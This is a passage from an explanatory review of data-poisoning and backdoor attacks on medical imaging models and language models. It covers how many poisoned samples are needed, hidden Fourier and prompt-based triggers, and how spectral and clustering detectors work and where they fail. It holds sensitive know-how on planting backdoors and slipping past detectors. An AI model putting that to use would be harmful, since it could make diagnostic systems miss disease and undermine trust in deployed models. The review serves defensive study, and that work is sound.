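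The researchers also tested a wider range of dataset sizes by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already trained language model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the ordinary training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and they got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the extra examples were unrelated to harmful requests. The researchers always included as many correctly refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, so the examples most likely to interfere with the backdoor didn't increase with the rest. By contrast, adding clean X-rays to a hospital dataset would normally also add correctly labelled X-rays of pneumonia patients.

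The figure of 250 documents also doesn't translate into 250 images. A language model learns by predicting each token, so 250 documents with at least 400 random tokens each after the trigger give it at least 100,000 predictions to learn from. A simple X-ray classifier learns from one label per image, so 250 images would give it only 250 labels.

The number of poisoned samples needed also depended on how closely together they appeared in training. Souly and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. At poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. But the attack needed more samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. When every sample in a batch was poisoned, it took about four batches of 1,024, or some 4,000 samples.

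They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned data. If so, extra clean images could help an attacker slightly by spreading the poisoned ones across more batches. With batches of 32, 250 randomly placed poisoned images would fall into about 170 different batches per epoch in a dataset of 10,000 images, and into nearly 250 in a dataset of a million.

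### Why extra clean images might make no difference

Abtahi and colleagues say the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant because training repeats them over many epochs. Repetition can strengthen a backdoor, but every epoch repeats the clean images too, so it can't explain why the size of the dataset wouldn't matter. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama for only one epoch, and the amount of clean data still made little difference.

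The way training uses batches offers a better explanation. Take the earlier example of a very simple model, in which only stamped images can change the trigger's weight. Call that weight w, let it start at zero, and give the trigger a value of 1 in stamped images. At each step, the training program averages the gradients over a batch of B images and multiplies the result by the learning rate η, which controls the size of the step. A stamped image labelled "healthy" then raises w by

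η(1 − p) / B

where p is the probability of "healthy" that the model currently gives that image. Adding more clean images creates more training steps, but the extra steps contain no stamped images. The total change in w therefore depends on the number of stamped images and the number of epochs, not on the number of clean images.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the batch size is 32, and training lasts five epochs. Before w changes, the model gives a stamped pneumonia X-ray a 5 per cent probability of being healthy. The table shows this probability after training if only w changes.

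| Stamped images | Exposures | Final probability of "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 18% |
| 250 | 1,250 | 50% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 91% |

These figures are the same for 10,000 clean images and for a million. But the figure of 250 assumes five epochs of training. With ten epochs, 125 stamped images would have the same effect. Matsuo and Takemoto trained for 50 epochs, so their 698 stamped images gave the model 34,900 exposures. Each poisoned image would have far less influence on a large model trained for one or two epochs.

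The size of the dataset matters again if the developer fixes the number of training steps instead of the number of epochs. For example, 10,000 steps with batches of 32 use 320,000 images. With a dataset of 10,000, the model trains on each image 32 times, so 250 stamped images give it 8,000 exposures. With a dataset of a million, the model trains on about a third of the images, so the same 250 stamped images give it about 80 exposures.

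Weight decay, a common technique that slightly shrinks a model's weights at every step, has a similar effect. Clean images still don't push w in any direction, but w shrinks during the steps they add. If each step removes a fraction ηλ of w, then an epoch with N images has N/B steps and shrinks w by about ηλwN/B. The k stamped images raise it by kη(1 − p)/B. The weight stops growing when these are equal, which gives

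w = (k/N) × (1 − p)/λ

At this limit, only the stamped images' share of the dataset matters. With the λ of 0.0002 that Schwarzschild and colleagues used, 250 stamped images in a dataset of a million could never raise the probability of "healthy" above about 13 per cent in the simple model. In a dataset of 10,000, the same 250 could eventually raise it to about 95 per cent.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to real networks, which can amplify a trigger through many layers. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors at poisoning rates far below 0.025 per cent. But further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, even though that text never contained the trigger. An attack that works at one dataset size could therefore still fail at a much larger one.

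Clean images weaken a backdoor more if some of them contain the trigger by chance. Suppose an attacker adds a mark to 250 pneumonia X-rays and labels them "healthy", the same mark appears on one in 1,000 clean X-rays, and 5 per cent of all clean X-rays show pneumonia. A dataset of a million would then contain about 50 marked pneumonia X-rays with correct labels, a fifth of the number with false labels. A dataset of 10 million would contain about 500, twice the number with false labels. An attacker who uses a common mark, such as a ruler or a printed letter, would need more poisoned images as the dataset grows.

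Nwadike and colleagues tested only one poisoning rate on one training set, as did Matsuo and Takemoto, so neither experiment can separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the training set. A direct test would keep the same 250 stamped X-rays while increasing the clean ones from 10,000 to 100,000 and beyond. Researchers would need to run it once with a fixed number of epochs and once with a fixed number of training steps, because the simple model predicts different results for the two.

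The final table compares the main experiments. For Nwadike and colleagues, it uses the looser standard of success and the three-pixel square.

| Study | Training data | Poisoning rate | Poison count | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | At most 112,120 X-rays | 40% | At most 44,848 | 99.9% (57.4% without poisoning) | AUROC 0.851 (0.846 without poisoning) |
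| Matsuo and Takemoto, target "normal" | 6,978 X-rays | 10% | 698 | At least 99% | 88.7% accuracy (originally 94.3%) |
| Matsuo and Takemoto, target "pneumonia" | 6,978 X-rays | 10% | 698 | At least 99% | 78.7% accuracy (originally 94.3%) |
| Matsuo and Takemoto, target "COVID-19" | 6,978 X-rays | 10% | 698 | 100% | 87.3% accuracy (originally 94.3%) |
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger | Coherent text without the trigger |
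| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger | Coherent text without the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, all model sizes | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Under 0.003% | 100 documents | Failed | Coherent text without the trigger |

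## Hidden triggers, segmentation and pretrained medical models

The chest X-ray experiments used small black or nearly white squares as triggers, which a reviewer might notice in the training set or a radiologist might notice at diagnosis. Even a simple mark can be hard to notice, though. Nwadike and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a single black pixel, which worked at least in its best training epochs. Later researchers built triggers that leave no distinct mark. But hiding the trigger doesn't hide the false label, and some of the most successful attacks require far more control than a dataset contributor has.

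### Spreading the trigger across the whole image

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves make one side of the picture darker than the other, and fine ones make up edges and texture. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). The position of an edge depends mostly on phase, so an image stays recognisable if only the amplitudes change.

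Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, used this to hide a trigger in medical images. They took an everyday photograph as the trigger image and blended some of its amplitudes into each image they wanted to poison. If a wave has amplitude A in the medical image and T in the photograph, its new amplitude is

A′ = (1 − α)A + αT

For skin images they set α to 0.15, so a wave with an amplitude of 1,000 in the skin image and 2,000 in the photograph gets a new amplitude of 850 + 300, or 1,150. They changed only the broadest waves, about 4 per cent of the total, and kept every phase. Reversing the transform then gives an image with slightly different shading but the same anatomy.

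They compared this method with three older triggers: a white square six pixels wide, a faint overlay of another photograph, and a slight warp of the whole image. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | Skin-lesion classification, 10% poisoned | Kidney-tumour segmentation, 30% poisoned | Endoscopic artefact detection, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 99.9 | 59.0 | 10.5 |
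| Overlaid photograph | 99.9 | 67.6 | 16.3 |
| Warp | 99.4 | 21.7 | 10.6 |
| FIBA | 99.5 | 71.4 | 16.6 |

The skin images came from the ISIC 2019 collection, which has 25,331 images in eight classes. The target class was actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. Every trigger worked almost perfectly. Accuracy on clean images was 85.4 per cent with FIBA, compared with 86.2 per cent for an unpoisoned model, so in classification an attacker can hide the trigger with almost no loss of performance. Saliency maps, which had exposed the black square on chest X-rays, also looked much like those of a clean model, because the trigger is spread across the image.

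The attack on endoscopy was meant to make a model mistake artefacts, such as glare or bubbles, for surgical instruments, but it failed for five out of six artefacts. The result is an improvement on the white square, as Feng and colleagues say, but it is poor evidence that detection models are vulnerable. The unpoisoned model was also bad at finding artefacts, scoring only 19 out of 100 on the standard measure, and a model can't mistake an artefact for an instrument if it never finds the artefact.

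The trigger was also less specific than intended. When the researchers blended in everyday photographs other than the chosen one, the backdoor still activated 83 per cent of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to unusual shading in general. To correct this, they added decoys, which were correctly labelled images blended with other photographs, and the rate fell to 7 per cent. They used as many decoys as poisoned images, so a fifth of the training images were altered. With two-thirds of the collection used for training, that is about 3,400 images, half of them falsely labelled. A contributor could submit decoys as ordinary files, but would need to supply a large part of the dataset. The researchers didn't test lower poisoning rates, so their results don't show whether 250 images would be enough.

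A dermatologist reviewing the training set would probably not notice the shading. Feng and colleagues show the images side by side but don't report asking clinicians to pick out the altered ones. The false label, such as "actinic keratosis" on a melanoma, would still be visible, so FIBA does not replace the clean-label attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. FIBA is more useful to an attacker at diagnosis, when the image has no label that could reveal the tampering.

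### Models that outline tumours

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as kidney, tumour or background. To poison one, an attacker changes part of the outline an expert has drawn. In the kidney experiment, which used CT scans from 210 patients, the researchers relabelled tumour as healthy kidney. The attack success rate is the share of tumour pixels that the model labels as kidney when the trigger is present.

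FIBA's trigger reduced the overlap between the predicted and true tumour from 54.5 to 21.0 per cent. Overlap here is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Part of FIBA's 71.4 per cent success rate is probably ordinary error, since even the unpoisoned model's overlap was only 56.2 per cent and the researchers give no success rate for that model. The warp's 21.7 per cent success rate may be mostly error, because the warp reduced the overlap by only about 3 points.

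Feng and colleagues argue that squares and warps do worse in segmentation because they damage the pixels that the model has to label. This is a good explanation for warps, which move tissue away from its outline, but a weaker one for the square, which covers few pixels and leaves most tumours untouched. The square's success rate had a standard deviation of 18 points over three runs, so its disadvantage against FIBA may be smaller than it looks.

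Another possible reason is distance. A classifier makes one prediction for the whole image, so a mark anywhere can influence it. A segmentation model labels each pixel separately and relies heavily on the pixels around it, so a mark in the corner may have little effect on how the model labels a tumour in the middle.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this, although it used street scenes rather than medical images. The attack poisoned only the training data. With a faint circle at the centre of a car, the model labelled 94 per cent of the car's pixels as road, compared with 70 per cent when the circle was elsewhere in the picture. Turning pavement into road required changing a large area, and one mark worked on 49 per cent of the pixels, while five marks worked on 93 per cent. Distance mattered much less when the attack made the model label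 cars as people, and the success rate was still 90 per cent with the mark outside the car.

Simple marks can work well as triggers in segmentation if they are placed well. Success rates ranged from 91 to 98 per cent across four kinds of attack and three networks. The researchers trained a substitute network to choose the best shape, size and position for the mark, but the shape hardly mattered, and a plain circle did about as well as a logo. Six defences, most of them designed for classifiers, gave little reliable protection.

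They also showed that a backdoor can target a single object. When they marked one car, the model mislabelled about 90 per cent of it but still labelled the other cars normally. If the same were possible on a CT scan, a model could miss one marked tumour while outlining the others correctly, which would be harder to notice than a blank result. But the attack needed enough examples to poison. It worked on 94 per cent of car pixels but only 1 per cent of train pixels, because the dataset had few trains. Someone trying to hide a rare kind of tumour might have the same problem.

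### Poisoning the data that adapts a pretrained model

Hospitals with little data often start from a model someone else has trained, and a backdoor in that model could affect everyone who uses it. MedCLIP, a foundation model for chest X-rays, is one such pretrained model. It converts images and text into lists of numbers and outputs the diagnosis whose description has the numbers closest to the image's.

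MedCLIP is trained by matching any image with any text that has the same label, which lets it use the many X-rays without reports and reports without X-rays. This matching also widens the effect of a wrong label. If someone labels a pneumonia X-ray "normal", training pulls it towards every description of a normal chest in the batch, not just one.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, tested backdoor attacks on MedCLIP. They added a trigger to some X-rays, changed the labels and trained the model further on a mixture of altered and clean images. Anyone who contributes labelled images for that further training could supply altered ones. In a second version, they first retrained the model with their own loss function, which pushed its numerical representations of triggered images away from those of clean ones. An attacker would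 need control of training to do this.

They used a square 32 pixels wide, covering about 2 per cent of the image, and a Fourier trigger modelled on FIBA. They tested two image networks, ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), on two X-ray collections.

| X-rays | Network | Trigger | Poisoned exposures | Success with poisoned data only | Success with altered training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
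| COVID-19 | ResNet | Square | 25,600 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| COVID-19 | ViT | Square | 12,800 | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| COVID-19 | ResNet | Fourier | 800 | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| COVID-19 | ViT | Fourier | 3,200 | 100% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | ResNet | Square | 4,800 | 50.8% | 63.2% |
| Pneumonia | ViT | Square | 1,600 | 34.4% | 47.3% |
| Pneumonia | ResNet | Fourier | 800 to 6,400 | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| Pneumonia | ViT | Fourier | 3,200 | 99.9% | 100% |

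The exposures are estimates, because Jin and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.05 per cent in the abstract, 0.5 per cent in the results section and 5 per cent in the conclusion. Their procedure poisons each image with a probability p, and they list values of p from 0.05 to 0.2, so the real rates were probably 5 to 20 per cent. Multiplying p by the batch size of 32 and the number of training steps gives the figures in the table. The abstract's claim that poisoning 0.05 per cent of the data is enough for 99 per cent success therefore probably understates the rate by a factor of at least 100.

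Jin and colleagues attributed the square's poor performance on the pneumonia images to how well it blended into the background. The estimates suggest another possible reason, which is that the model was exposed to far fewer poisoned images there than in the COVID-19 tests. The Fourier trigger needed fewer exposures than the square. With ResNet and the COVID-19 images, 800 exposures were enough for a success rate of 91 per cent.

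Even when the researchers attacked using only poisoned data, they had more control than a contributor would. They raised the share of poisoned images until the backdoor worked, then adjusted the number of training steps. Some of these attacks also reduced the model's accuracy. With the Fourier trigger and ViT, accuracy on clean COVID-19 images was 63.8 per cent when the researchers only poisoned the data and 77.4 per cent when they also altered the training. A developer might well reject the less accurate model.

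### Publishing a model or prompt with a backdoor inside

An attacker who controls training can also publish the trained model for others to download. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images* (2022) describes a test of this with ten networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers trained them further on 100,000 of those photographs, 10,000 of which carried a white square five pixels wide and a false label, usually "tench", a kind of fish. They then adapted each network to detect pneumonia using 1,800 clean chest X-rays, allowing every layer to change.

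The square still worked in most of the networks, even though the new task didn't involve fish. But the attacker couldn't have chosen the diagnosis. The researchers measured success by whichever class the square pushed predictions towards after retraining, which could have been "pneumonia" or "normal". An attacker who wanted to hide disease would have needed that class to be "normal" by chance.

The backdoor disappeared from three networks, VGG-16, VGG-19 and MobileNet. The researchers thought this was because these networks were small, but VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, while DenseNet-121, in which the backdoor survived, has about 8 million. VGG-16 has fewer layers than DenseNet-121, so depth may matter more than the number of parameters.

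A developer can also adapt a foundation model without changing its parameters. In prompt learning, the developer trains only a short list of numbers, called a prompt, that goes in front of the name of each diagnosis. A few dozen images per class may therefore be enough, and the prompt is easy to share.

Hanif and colleagues introduced BAPLe, a way to hide a backdoor in a prompt, in 2024, and Khan, Nawaz and colleagues studied it in *BAPLe++* (2026). The attacker trains the prompt and the trigger together so that each makes the other more effective. The trigger combines faint noise, which changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, with a patch 24 pixels wide in the bottom left corner. The noise is very hard to see, but the patch is not, so BAPLe doesn't fully overcome the objection about visible marks.

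The tests used 32 images per class and a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, or about 3 poisoned images out of 64 in a task with two classes and 14 out of 288 in a task with nine. The table gives the results in per cent for four foundation models and six datasets, three of chest X-rays and three of microscope images of tissue. "Patch" and "FIBA" are attacks with a fixed trigger.

| Model and dataset | Patch | FIBA | BAPLe | BAPLe after JPEG compression | BAPLe after prompt repair | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, BAPLe prompt |
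|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 51.0 | 51.1 | 99.6 | 55.1 | 5.1 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 99.5 | 46.0 | 33.4 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 28.4 | 29.2 | 99.1 | 50.3 | 19.2 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 97.5 | 72.9 | 100 | 88.4 | 54.4 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 94.2 | 61.4 | 99.9 | 79.4 | 30.8 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 100 | 72.2 | 99.6 | 83.7 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 36.8 |
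| PLIP, Kather | 60.1 | 30.3 | 98.2 | 55.5 | 21.2 | 90.8 | 87.8 |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 74.8 | 61.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 62.3 | 55.3 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 36.9 | 92.0 | 90.2 |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 15.1 | 17.4 | 95.5 | 45.3 | 66.6 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 75.7 | 59.7 | 90.5 | 68.7 | 51.6 | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 51.8 | 54.7 | 82.0 | 60.2 | 66.4 | 90.6 | 90.3 |

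BAPLe succeeded at least 82 per cent of the time and usually left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. The main exception was MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, where accuracy fell by 11 points.

BAPLe's attacker runs the training, either as a company that a hospital pays to adapt a model or as someone who posts prompts online, so its results do not show that a contributor could plant a backdoor with three images. The fixed triggers are a better guide to what a contributor could do, and they were much less reliable. FIBA's success rate ranged from 17 to 73 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent when it could change a whole network. The visible patch beat FIBA in eight of the twelve tests, so hiding the trigger usually made the attack less successful in this setting.

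None of these experiments poisoned the data used to pretrain a medical foundation model. PLIP learned mainly from Twitter posts and QuiltNet mainly from YouTube videos, so strangers could have supplied some of their training images. Jin and colleagues think such an attack would be difficult because the poisoned images would be a tiny part of the training data. Souly and colleagues' results on language models give reason to doubt that, but nobody has shown that those results hold for medical images.

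Khan and colleagues also tested prompts and triggers made for one model on another. When those made for MedCLIP were used on BioMedCLIP, the attack success rate was less than 10 percentage points below that of an attack made for BioMedCLIP. The drop was much larger for those made for BioMedCLIP and used on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, transfer worked best on the DigestPath images, but accuracy on clean DigestPath images fell substantially, so a hospital that tested the borrowed prompt would have reason to reject it.

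Their proposed repair, DePLe, learns a new prompt from a small set of clean images while keeping it away from the suspect one. It minimises

classification loss − average squared distance between the two prompts' class descriptions

where each description is the list of numbers that the model produces for a diagnosis. The repair cut BAPLe's success rate on MedCLIP's COVID images from 99.6 to 5.1 per cent, but on two of QuiltNet's datasets the backdoor still worked about two-thirds of the time. Some of the remaining success may not come from the prompt at all. The attacker computed the noise for an image network that the repair leaves unchanged, so it may still mislead that network in the way an evasion attack would.

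The researchers compared DePLe with blurring, compression and other ways of cleaning the image. A more obvious comparison would be with discarding the suspect prompt and learning a new one from the same clean images. They report that DePLe gave better accuracy than a new prompt in several cases, but they don't report whether it was better at removing the backdoor.

### Resizing, compression and other scanners

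A trigger has to survive any processing an image goes through before it reaches the model. Many models shrink images to 224 pixels across. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, a square three pixels wide would shrink to about a third of a pixel and largely disappear. An attacker could use a bigger square, but it would be easier to see.

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which should damage faint noise more than a solid patch. In tests by Khan and colleagues, strong compression reduced BAPLe's success rate to between 45 and 88 per cent, and blurring reduced it to between 52 and 91 per cent. Some of these reductions are large, but neither step is a dependable defence. The patch may account for much of the attack's remaining success. The white square used by Jin and colleagues was even more resistant. In the version with altered training, distorting and shifting the X-rays before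 diagnosis only reduced its success rate from 99.8 to 98.1 per cent.

FIBA's trigger should survive resizing and compression fairly well, since both mainly affect an image's high frequencies and the trigger is in the low ones, but Feng and colleagues didn't test this. They did train the skin model on randomly flipped and rotated images, and the attack still worked, though many of the older clean-label attacks could not withstand such changes.

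A change of scanner might be a bigger obstacle. Scanners and cameras differ in brightness, contrast and colour, and those differences change the same broad waves that carry FIBA's trigger. Even routine dataset preparation, such as the colour correction in HAM10000, could interfere with it. A new camera with unusual colours might also activate the backdoor by accident, as most everyday photographs did without decoys. The model would then give the attacker's diagnosis to patients whose images nobody had altered, and the hospital would be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

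### Marks that are already in medical images

Jin and colleagues point out that many medical images already contain something like a trigger, such as a coloured box in an endoscopy image or a bright marker on an X-ray, and that medical labels are often wrong. They suggest that many datasets are, in effect, already poisoned. That claim is too strong, because a marker becomes a trigger only if images with the marker tend to have the same wrong label. Jin and colleagues give no evidence of this pattern, and random labelling errors would not produce it.

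An attacker might still choose a natural marker because it would surprise nobody. It might also work without a break-in to a hospital's computers. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could print a trigger as a sticker and place it in the street. Similarly, a small object beside a mole could act as a trigger in a photograph that a patient takes at home. As with rulers in skin photographs, correctly labelled images that contain the same marker would make the attack harder.

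*StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this difficulty. It uses backdoors in segmentation models to help owners recognise stolen copies. The owner controls the training and adds a trigger to half the images. When the trigger is present, the model raises the probability it gives to background pixels from about 0 to 0.05, which is too little to change the outline of an organ or tumour but enough for a simple program to detect. The owner can then send triggered images to a suspected copy and look for the signal, provided the copy outputs its probabilities and not just the finished outline.

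The researchers tried four triggers: noise, text, a coloured patch and a black edge. On heart MRI scans, most combinations of trigger and model worked more than 90 per cent of the time. On colonoscopy images, which often already contain text, patches and black edges, the triggers worked much less often against several models. For Trans-UNet, one of the five models, the success rate with a black edge fell from 99 per cent on the heart scans to 52 per cent on the colonoscopy images.

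The colonoscopy training set was also much smaller, with 1,160 images against 10,210, which could explain a general decline but not the results for SAM, a large pretrained segmentation model. On colonoscopy images, the attack success rate on SAM stayed above 98 per cent with noise, text and the coloured patch, but fell to 77 per cent with the black edge. The black edge was also the weakest trigger for SAM on retinal photographs, which usually have a black surround, at 86 per cent compared with about 99 per cent for the others.

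## Whether poisoned images and backdoored models can be detected and repaired

A trigger that nobody notices in an image may still be detectable inside the network that learned it. The two standard detectors look for it there, so they need both the training images and a network trained on them. Other defences use a small set of trusted images, repair the finished model, or compare its answers with those of another model. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic model often has only the model, so it can't use most of these methods.

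### How the two standard detectors work

A backdoored network gives the same diagnosis to a healthy X-ray and a stamped pneumonia X-ray because it detects clear lungs in the first and the stamp in the second. The features it computes for the two images should therefore differ.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a score for every training image. The maintainer trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the images with one label, and averages their features. The next step is to find the direction v along which the features in that class vary most. Image i then gets the score

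s_i = ((f_i − f̄) · v)²

where f_i is the image's features and f̄ is the class average. If the poisoned images form a separate clump, the direction of greatest variation tends to run from the clump to the clean images, so the poisoned ones get high scores. The maintainer removes the top scorers from every class and trains a new network from scratch.

In a simplified example, all clean images labelled "healthy" sit at 0 along this direction, all poisoned ones sit at 1, and 5 per cent of the class is poisoned. The class average is then 0.05. A clean image scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and a poisoned one scores 0.95², or about 0.90, which is 361 times as much.

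Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with small marks such as a single coloured pixel. In one test, the attack used 250 poisoned images, equal to 5 per cent of a class, and succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Removing the highest-scoring images often eliminated every poisoned image, and the retrained network misclassified marked images about as rarely as one trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between photographs obscure the mark. Training makes the mark easier to find because the network learns to amplify it.

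The method also discards a lot of good data. The maintainer has to guess the largest possible number of poisoned images and remove one and a half times that many from each class, since any class could be the target. If the guess is 250 and the dataset has ten classes, the maintainer removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. A rare diagnosis with only 300 images would disappear from the dataset.

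Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed splitting the images in each class into two groups by similarity. Their method compresses each image's features from the network's last hidden layer to a few numbers, then groups the images with k-means, a standard clustering method. In their tests, k-means put more than 99 per cent of poisoned images in a different group from the clean ones.

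K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the maintainer must then decide whether either one is suspicious. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split about evenly, while a class that was 10 per cent poisoned split roughly 10 to 90. A second check measures how well separated the groups are. A third, slower but more direct, is to train a new network without one of the groups and have it classify the images left out. If it classifies most of the images labelled "healthy" as "pneumonia", their labels are probably false.

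Chen and colleagues also suggest averaging the images in a suspicious group so that a person can look at the result. A black square always in the same corner would show up clearly in the average, but faint shading would not.

Both detectors depend on the poisoned images forming a distinct group. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, may not separate poisoned images clearly from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers specified which class to search.

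### A test on small chest X-rays

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both detectors on PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 training X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia and shrunk to 28 pixels across, and on CIFAR-10 for comparison. Tamang stamped a white square three pixels wide on 0, 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training images and changed their labels to the target class, which was "normal" for the X-rays. Tamang ran each setting five times with different random starting points.

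The clustering detector flagged the smaller group only if it made up at most 35 per cent of its class. Without this limit, it would flag part of every clean class. Tamang also combined the two detectors by averaging each image's clustering flag (0 or 1) with the rank of its spectral score within its class (scaled from 0 to 1).

In the table, AUROC measures how well a detector ranks poisoned images above clean ones. The "ceiling" column gives the AUROC that the spectral method would reach if it ranked every poisoned image above every clean one in its class. This column is not from Tamang.

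| Images | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Ceiling | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
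| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 100% | 75.6% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 3.9% | 77.9% | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 76.8% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 76.2% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 76.2% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% | 0.545 |

Detection worked very well on the X-rays. Clustering and the spectral score together had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate, mostly because of clustering. At 10 per cent poisoning, clustering flagged 2,344 of 2,355 poisoned images over the five runs and no clean ones. Those yes-or-no flags alone give an AUROC of 0.998, so adding the spectral score did not help.

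The spectral method came close to the best result possible when scores are ranked within each class. This ranking makes the top-ranked images of a clean class look as suspicious as those of the poisoned class. If 28 per cent of one class is poisoned, even a perfect ranking spreads the poisoned images over the top 28 per cent of ranks, where clean images from the other class also appear. The best possible result is then 0.900, and the method reached 0.894.

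Tamang also tried flagging an image only when clustering marked it as suspicious and its spectral score was in the top tenth of its class. In the one run reported in detail, this caught only 145 of 235 poisoned images, while clustering alone caught all of them. The combined rule could not have caught more than 145, because that is a tenth of the 1,449 images in the target class.

Clean accuracy was close to normal at poisoning rates of 1 and 5 per cent but fell from 86.6 to 75.6 per cent at 10 per cent. One of the five runs caused most of the fall. Its accuracy was 46.8 per cent, lower than if it had labelled every X-ray as pneumonia, while the other four averaged 82.8 per cent. Tamang does not know why that run went wrong. A developer would reject a model that inaccurate whether or not a detector had flagged the data.

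The experiment was an easy test for the detectors because it used only one trigger, a visible square slightly more than a tenth of the image's width. Tamang did not try triggers designed to evade detection, such as FIBA's shading. The work also has a single author, and nobody has yet reported an independent replication.

### Too many poisoned images, or too few

At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any run, although the backdoor worked 97.2 per cent of the time. The probable cause is the 35 per cent limit. If the target class originally makes up a share q of the dataset and the attacker relabels a share p of the dataset into it, the poisoned share of the class becomes

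p / (p + q)

Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10 per cent of the data, so at a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the target class is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 0.5. The smaller k-means group would then be about half the class, too large to flag. On PneumoniaMNIST, the normal class started at 25.8 per cent of the data, so the same poisoning rate gave a poisoned share of only 0.28. Tamang calls this explanation consistent with the results but unconfirmed, because nobody checked how k-means had divided the class.

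Raising the limit to 50 per cent would not solve the problem, because clean classes also split about evenly and could be flagged. Even with the limit at 35 per cent, two of the five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. The reclassification check that Chen and colleagues proposed does not depend on size, but if the maintainer removes the clean half of the class, the new network has only poisoned examples of it, so the clean half may look suspicious too.

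Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but the method's formula suggests a reason. In the simplified example with clean images at 0 and poisoned ones at 1, the class average equals the poisoned share, e. A poisoned image therefore scores ((1 − e)/e)² times as much as a clean one. The ratio is 361 when e is 5 per cent, 4 when it is a third, and 1 when it is half. At half, both groups are equally far from the average, so the scores can't be used to separate them. Tran and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also applies only when less than half of the class is poisoned.

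Rare diagnoses are the most exposed to this problem. If a disease accounts for 100 images in a dataset of 10,000, an attacker who relabels 54 other images as that disease exceeds the 35 per cent limit by poisoning about half a per cent of the dataset.

An attacker who wants missed diagnoses would more likely target the "healthy" class, which is often the largest, and the poisoned share may then be too small to find. Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if the averages of the poisoned and clean images are at least √(6/e) standard deviations apart, where e is the poisoned share. For a share of 5 per cent, that is about 11 standard deviations. For 250 poisoned images added to 900,000 healthy ones, as might happen in the pneumonia scenario of Abtahi and colleagues, it is about 147. Detection might still succeed at shorter distances, but the guarantee would no longer apply. K-means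 would probably split such a large class along some ordinary difference, such as the type of scanner, instead of separating out the poisoned images. Tamang's lowest poisoning rate was 1 per cent, or 40 times the rate in the pneumonia scenario.

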